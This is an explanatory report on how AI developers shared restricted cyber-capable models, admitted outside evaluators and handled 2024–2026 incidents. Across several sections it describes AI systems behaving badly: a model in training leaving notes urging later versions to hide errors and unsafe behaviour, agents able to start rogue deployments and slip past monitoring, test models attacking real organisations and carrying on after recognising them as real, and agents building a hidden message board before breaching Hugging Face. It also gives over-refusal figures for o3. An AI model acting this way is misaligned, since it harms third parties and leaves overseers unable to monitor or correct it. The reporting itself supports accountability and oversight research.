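Under Glasswing, Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities unrelated to hacking. OpenAI offers Astra to the public but restricts certain functions. Withholding a whole model is safer if people can get round its filters, but restricting functions deprives ordinary users of much less. Restricting functions also lets a developer relax different filters for different vetted users, such as a hospital's security team and a firm that runs simulated attacks.

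Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement within months. On 2 June it said that no developer it knew of, including itself, had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. Before mid-June it had released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public. It did this largely by accepting less precise safeguards. Fable 5 blocked work that could serve either attack or defence, and Fortune reports that it passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Defenders who needed to do such work had to apply for access to Mythos or accept these limits.

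A head start helps less in biology, because nobody can send the public a fix for every pathogen a model might help someone make. Access to biological models may therefore have to stay selective for much longer.

### Who decided

At launch, Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms, while discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The government soon had a say in who could use it. In April the White House opposed a plan to expand access to about 120 organisations, citing security. According to press accounts, officials were also concerned about computing capacity, but Anthropic denied that this was a constraint.

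The two concerns call for different remedies. If more organisations with access mean more leaks, Anthropic could vet them better or offer repairs without direct access to the model. If computing power is short, every new user leaves less for the others. Somebody then has to decide whose defence comes first, and a government that expects to use the model itself is not neutral in that decision.

The June expansion took the programme well beyond 120 organisations, after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Ten days later, officials issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the end of the month, they let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to DW (2026). Also in June, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 at the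 government's request.

By October the US government had a formal role, since Anthropic reviews each applicant for the Specialized tier with US officials. This has advantages, because officials may know from classified intelligence that an applicant is a front for a foreign state, and a company should probably not decide alone who may rehearse attacks on a power grid. But no other government has an equivalent role, although a bad decision would also harm a European grid operator's customers. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic provides no independent appeal in either case.

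### Those left out

Smaller firms, open-source maintainers, and foreign governments and banks complained that they could not use a model that might expose their own systems. Maintainers and individual researchers can now apply for Defense access, and the June group included organisations abroad. But the October tiers came six months after the launch, and later access does not make up for the time organisations spent waiting.

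One complaint about incumbents is that early partners became safer sooner than their competitors, which a bank or cloud company can use to win customers, as happened to a small degree with Meltdown. Another is that early access favoured established security companies over start-ups. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were using Mythos Preview in April, and in August Anthropic began working with partners to put Mythos 5 into the partners' products. A start-up with a better idea but no access would have been competing against the model as well as the companies. Under the current rules, such a firm can apply to offer a service or a tightly limited product, but it needs separate approval for each. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers instruct the model freely.

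Anthropic also benefits from the scheme. Its credits pay only for its own models, and a security team that spends six months building its procedures around Mythos has a reason to keep using it when the credits run out. This doesn't make the programme insincere, but the developer's commercial interest and the public's interest in security overlap only partly, and a developer that chooses partners alone doesn't have to say where the two interests diverge.

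Anthropic can still argue that giving a few organisations a short head start protects everyone, including those left out. This is convincing for shared software, because anyone who installs the repairs benefits, whether or not they had access to Mythos. The flaws published on Anthropic's dashboard include some in Linux, FreeBSD and the encryption library OpenSSL. One repaired flaw would have let an attacker imitate a bank's website perfectly. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices.

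The argument is weaker for flaws in a partner's private systems, where the benefit goes to the partner and its customers. It also assumes that excluded organisations can install repairs quickly, which many hospitals and local governments cannot do. Help with installing updates could benefit them more than a model that finds further flaws. For them, the more relevant complaint may be that Anthropic spent much more at the launch on discovery ($100 million in credits) than on repair ($4 million in cash).

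### Resilience without a comparison group

Nobody knows how much safer the model made the partners, because nobody has observed the same organisations without it. They were among the best-equipped software companies in the world and would have found some of these flaws anyway, especially once the publicity around Mythos made security a priority. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The same team searched both versions, so the difference is hard to explain by skill alone, but the team may have had better tools or more time for the later search. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the 271 flaws an attacker would have used.

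Data on actual attacks are scarce and ambiguous. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributed to Anthropic. Todd cites an earlier VulnCheck finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. These numbers may be low because repairs came in time or because most of the flaws were never worth attacking. Todd quotes Aviv Nahum, head of the security firm Above Security, who points out that attackers choose flaws they can reach, at a cost that makes the attack worthwhile. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, and they exclude attacks that nobody has detected.

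Anthropic could have learned more, with little extra effort, by randomising the order in which it scanned open-source projects of similar importance. It could then have estimated the benefit of scanning by comparing later attacks on the projects it scanned first with attacks on those still waiting. Comparing the first 50 organisations with the 150 that joined two months later is less useful, because Anthropic chose the two groups for different reasons.

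The programmes added some lasting resilience, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even if Anthropic withdraws the model. Protection against flaws in new code is more fragile, because a security team that relies on Mythos to find them needs regular access to the model. A team that could also use OpenAI's models would cope better if one company had an outage or a dispute with its customers. But in June 2026 the US government restricted access to both companies' models, so two suppliers under one government may not be a full backup for a defender in Frankfurt or Mumbai.

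## Outside evaluators and rival developers inside the laboratories

The organisations in Project Glasswing used a developer's model to look for flaws in their own software. Other outsiders look for flaws in the models, and a few have begun to examine how developers train and supervise those models. That takes deeper access, and a developer has more to lose from what the outsiders find.

### Rivals test each other's models

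In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's ordinary API and relaxed some of its own filters so that they would not interrupt the other's tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI saw Claude's reasoning and quoted passages of it.

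For the most laborious part of its assessment, Anthropic had a version of Claude Opus 4 without refusal training invent difficult situations and play the user in them, sometimes for 80 turns. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. On most tests, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. When their opening instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed advice on attacking sporting events and making bombs, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing too readily with the user, and some ended up encouraging simulated users who had described delusions. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

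OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that tempt models to invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Neither company presented the results as a ranking, with good reason. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had written to defeat OpenAI's own models, so Claude's high score may mean only that it has different weaknesses. Anthropic used one of its own models as a judge, and experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like theirs.

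It is also unclear how much either company learned. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results largely agreed with its own findings and research priorities, although some of Anthropic's scenarios were new to it, such as those where a model might report an organisation's wrongdoing. A rival's agreement is still some evidence, since a rival has little reason to flatter. But each company was about to publish findings on the other, which gave both a reason to be polite, and they exchanged results beforehand. The exercise also came too late to prevent a bad release, because all six models were already public. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

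OpenAI hoped that standard tools would make later rounds easier, but there is no clear public record of a second round. Independent evaluators have since had much deeper access inside the companies than either rival had.

### Why evaluators asked for more than the finished model

Developers run models on their own systems before anyone outside can use them, so some of the danger comes before release. METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage the risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, while still in training, began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might never learn of such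 notes.

A finished model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are deceiving their developers, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access. If a model can tell a test from real use, running more tests of the same kind adds little evidence. Training records may show whether the developer rewarded deception by mistake, and records of internal use show what the model did when it was not being tested.

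METR tried out a broader kind of assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

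METR could not have reached that conclusion by querying public products, because the conclusion depended partly on how closely each company monitored its agents. The four companies also took part at the same time, so METR could describe a risk across the industry without singling one out. This protected the companies' reputations but gives readers little help in judging which company is most careful. METR said it had tried not to invite such comparisons.

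Apollo Research makes another argument for letting outsiders assess training runs. A developer understands its own training best, but working out how a model learns to scheme takes different skills, which do little to help a company sell its products. An outside group could bring those skills together and use them at several companies. It could also read confidential records and publish only its conclusion. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if such assessments become normal, since no group can build the expertise from one visit to one cooperative company.

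Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train its model on them, even by accident, and a good score would mean nothing. An evaluator working on the developer's own computers may find it difficult to keep the questions secret.

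### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its main terms on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices and computers at the company and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally intends to share details when an assessment requires them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working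 on the same risks.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. It too will have less access than METR for now.

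OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, giving each a defined subject rather than giving one team broad access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training.

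| Evaluator | Developer | What it may examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what an internal risk team can see | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Models and safeguards, with less access than METR | Fewer rights than METR |
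| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Agreed models, training data and code; approved staff | Apollo; OpenAI can redact evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Versions of one model saved during training, and records of that run | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's staff, with some publication |

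The broad and narrow arrangements suit different purposes. A team with a defined question knows what data to ask for and when it has finished, and the developer can prepare the data in advance, but someone has to think of the question first. METR's team at Anthropic can follow up unexpected findings, which is how auditors often find the most serious problems, although six people cannot follow up everything in a company of that size. At OpenAI, METR can choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run.

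Among the outside evaluators, METR has the clearest funding arrangements. It takes no payment for assessing risk and has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR would therefore not lose a fee by publishing a critical report, but the companies could withdraw its access, which no donor can replace.

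The commercial evaluators have other interests. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Clubic, Anthropic's criteria require that an evaluator own no part of the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that scared customers away from frontier models could hurt that business.

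Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But the public learns less from a contractor's advice to a client than from an assessor's report, so the seven arrangements are not all the same kind of check.

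### What evaluators have found so far

The reports published by November 2026 came mostly from earlier and shorter visits. In March, METR reported on an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. At both companies, the researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or get round security controls.

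In three weeks, one or two visitors found previously unknown weaknesses in systems that specialists had built and maintained. This supports the argument for a second team, as Los Alamos and Livermore's reviews of each other's weapons did, but it does not show that the second team has to come from outside. Another group inside the company, with the same instructions and three weeks set aside for the work, might have found as much. Nobody has run that comparison, though it would take few resources.

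According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of the weaknesses could help an attacker, or a model that learned from the published text. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

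Evaluators have also reviewed the developers' own arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it considers its models safe enough. METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on AI doing AI research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with the updated review (METR, 2026). In October and November, METR published reviews of two parts of the August report. The embedded assessments at OpenAI have not yet produced public results.

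### Control over what evaluators publish

Evaluators had to negotiate hard for the right to publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in an October report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October.

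Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports and removed only confidential information. These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters reported, because a company can control a report's effect by removing evidence without changing the conclusion.

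The companies feared that evaluators would leak secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because evaluators can pass on know-how unintentionally and are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

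But these remedies conflict with the reasons for having outside evaluators. Apollo's argument depends on specialists applying what they learn at one company to the next, which a strict ban on working for two companies would prevent. An employee who talks to an evaluator while a manager watches may leave out the most important information. Anthropic's arrangement with METR tries to avoid both problems by separating the embedded team from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. METR can then serve several developers even if each staff member serves only one.

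Anthropic also agreed not to veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories settled in advance, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Under similar terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

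These rights are stronger than those in METR's four-company exercise, where any company could withdraw without explanation before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore could not know whether a fifth company had started and left. METR did not need approval for the public report as a whole, but it admitted that, partly to preserve its working relationships, it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor central to its assessment. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

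The same pressure affected METR and Redwood's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received fuller records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by its conclusions but said they had taken into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. An evaluator that has to consider whether it will be invited back may write a report that is accurate throughout but gentler than the evidence warrants.

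### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

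Wang's case concerned an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the company's IT staff to remove that access. All three said the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a fuller statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the company agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to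 comment.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, an employee who helps an evaluator has to judge how much to disclose, and a wrong judgement can end a career. Unsure employees will probably disclose less. A written rule about what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would protect honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators asking for protection from retaliation, broad access, and control over findings.

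The three had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR in November, so it did not pull back, at least not completely.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman had pledged "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' tasks were very narrow. She added that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. Korbak said the company was quietly walking back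 its promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their work, but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge.

OpenAI answered that the industry had no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI had a process for confirming what they learned informally. OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord calls for independent assessment but does not specify how it should work, so OpenAI could comply with it without meeting Altman's standard.

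How much the missing access matters depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. Apollo needs training records far more than staff messages to learn whether training rewarded a model for deception. It would need the messages, and perhaps a private conversation with the person who gave the warning, to learn whether a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI's arrangements are therefore better suited to examining its models than its management. The Challenger launch went wrong because of how managers treated a known fault, which an evaluator with all the rocket's test data might have missed.

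### Cooperation between competitors

Rival developers also share information directly about threats and about weaknesses in their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work against another's. The Forum also supports outside assessment, particularly for models near dangerous levels of capability, but says that such assessment cannot replace a company's own safety work.

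In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He compared this to the way airlines cooperate (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). The three companies are also planning a body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

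Common standards could solve several problems with embedded evaluation. If every developer had to accept the same minimum terms, no evaluator would need to soften a report to keep its access, and no company could gain by choosing a less demanding evaluator. But the companies under evaluation would set these standards, and they could adopt terms that suit them and then call anything stricter unreasonable.

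### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to raise prices, limit output or hold back products. This protects customers, who benefit when each company fears that another will offer something better. An agreement between AI developers to delay their next models would limit that competition, whatever its purpose.

Sharing technical threat data is much easier to defend. If OpenAI tells Google about a way of getting round safeguards, both can protect their models and still decide independently what to sell, when and at what price. A legal analysis on Mondaq compares this to sharing cyber threat information, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to raise concerns if properly designed. That statement covered technical material, such as the signs of an attack, but not companies' plans, costs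 or output. Discussions of release dates, spending on training or the pace of development fall much closer to what the law forbids, as do some discussions of what unreleased models can do.

Current and former officials were sceptical in autumn 2026 about changing the law for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said AI had no exemption from existing laws. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

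OpenAI agreed that it did not need an exemption, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The exemption would mainly give companies certainty, because official guidance can set out what the government will not prosecute but does not stop a private company from suing them.

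None of this would clearly permit an agreement to slow down, which in Gan's model reduces the danger far more than audits do. The law therefore most readily accepts the kind of cooperation least able to end a race. Exchanging capability results could make a highly decisive race more dangerous, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A limit set by Congress would avoid the legal problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, but President Trump opposed any such limit.

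Ferguson's worry about smaller firms applies to safety standards as well as to slowdowns. Suppose the planned body required every developer to house a team of evaluators for months, and governments and large customers then bought only from developers that met the standard. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a company with 50 employees might not be able to, and it might leave the market even if its models were safe. Developers of open-weight models would have a further problem if the standard also required them to be able to withdraw a model after release.

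The expense is sometimes justified, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. A fairer standard would base a developer's duties on what its model can do and how widely the developer uses it internally, so a firm with a weak model would have to prove little. The standards body could give votes to smaller developers, customers and independent researchers, and publish its reasons for each rule. Mondaq's analysis similarly advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly and consider whom it might exclude.

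### Access without authority

The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators investigate and, to varying degrees, publish their findings, but give them no power to stop a training run, delay a release or require a repair. Developers have acted on findings anyway. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI repaired weaknesses that METR and Redwood reported. METR also expected Anthropic to revise a risk report. An outsider's documentation of a fault may also help a safety team persuade managers to fix it.

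These cases were fairly easy because the repairs also protected the company and did not require it to give up a product. A finding that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test. By holding the model back, the developer might lose months of revenue and its lead over a rival. The evaluator could only publish a warning, perhaps without the most persuasive evidence, and if the evaluator reported late, the model might already be in use.

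Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot choose the examiners or end their visit when it dislikes a finding. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and decided how much access to give them.

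There are reasons not to give METR an examiner's powers. Nobody elected it, it can make mistakes, and employees might speak less freely to someone who could shut down their project. Evaluators can instead supply evidence to people who already have authority. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and wider risks from AI agents. A legislature or regulator can act on such evidence without trusting the developer's own account, but only if it has the legal power and the will.

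A developer could also agree in advance that a particular finding, such as evidence that a model had disabled its own monitoring, would automatically pause the model's use for two weeks while a second evaluator checked the finding. The earlier argument for letting any one reviewer impose a short stop applies here too, and a false alarm would interrupt the product for days instead of ending it. The developer would still have to keep its promise if the pause came at a very bad time, so a contract or law would bind it more firmly than a blog post.

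## Incidents under shared access and under concentrated control

Like medical case reports on single patients, the AI incidents of 2024 to 2026 can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In some incidents, a developer had given outsiders access to its models. In others, one company or one government had sole control.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company. Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access two weeks later,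 after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group had reportedly used the model regularly but avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, so the known harm was small. The delay in detection is more worrying, because Anthropic could not cut off intruders it did not know about, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

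David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies in the programme (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The leak formula supports his general point. But the contractor's job was to evaluate models, and a developer that shares a model with no partners may still hire contractors to test it. Stricter control of contractors' accounts might have prevented this leak, but a shorter list of partners probably would not have. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* similarly treats the leak as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's policy.

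Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get the model, China must already have it. He offered no evidence for this, and the forum had an insider.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

AI companies measure models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Between April and July 2026, some practice networks were unintentionally connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations. The models treated the attacks as part of the exercise, at least at first.

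bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the harm in each case. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour before it disappeared. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine. The attacks needed no great skill, since they used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, as PBS reports. Even so, two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

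Anthropic had not noticed either. It began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified the three cases the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it might have continued testing the same way for months. This is good evidence that rivals should share incident reports, which requires no access to anyone's model.

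Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several leading developers, ran the practice networks. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular, and that the developers blamed a "misconfiguration". Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated, and that no problems remained unresolved. According to ComplexDiscovery, it attributed Meta's incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. OpenAI reported its case on 4 August, separately from the attack on Hugging Face.

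The companies did not put all the blame on Irregular. Anthropic said many factors had contributed. In a statement quoted in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it said it was fixing them "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic had chosen to run the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, and it could have checked the network or read the records sooner.

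OpenAI's worst incident began on its own systems, which weakens the case for concentrating this testing in-house. It matters more that several developers depended on one testing company, so one fault affected them all, as in other common-cause failures. If each developer had used a different tester, a single fault would have reached fewer organisations, but there would have been more networks that someone could set up badly. Having a second team confirm that a practice network is closed before a test begins would have worked under either arrangement and cost little.

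### Copying a model by querying it

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. They send it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid customers to build competing models this way.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why each account could pass for an ordinary customer's. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to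 draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models.

These figures come from the developers, who have a commercial interest in portraying rivals as copiers, and outsiders cannot check how the developers linked the accounts to particular companies. The figures also count attempts at copying, not how much the copiers gained. Sixteen million answers might have saved them years of work or a few weeks, depending on what they asked and already knew.

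Still, the cases show a weakness in hosting, because closing an account does not take back the answers it has already received. To prevent copying altogether, a developer would have to stop selling the model to the public. Selective access would reduce the risk but would exclude almost everyone. Developers could do more to prevent copying by telling one another how they recognise accounts used for it, because a copier blocked by one company can move to another.

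The dispute over concentration includes whether copying is harmful. Anthropic warned that the copies might lack its safeguards. Someone who fears a monopoly more than misuse might welcome anything that shortens the period of exclusivity, even if it breaks a contract.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside OpenAI, during tests of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. It came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

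OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that the agents had built without permission to communicate with one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board. They decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded a shared service, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

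Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

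The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts.

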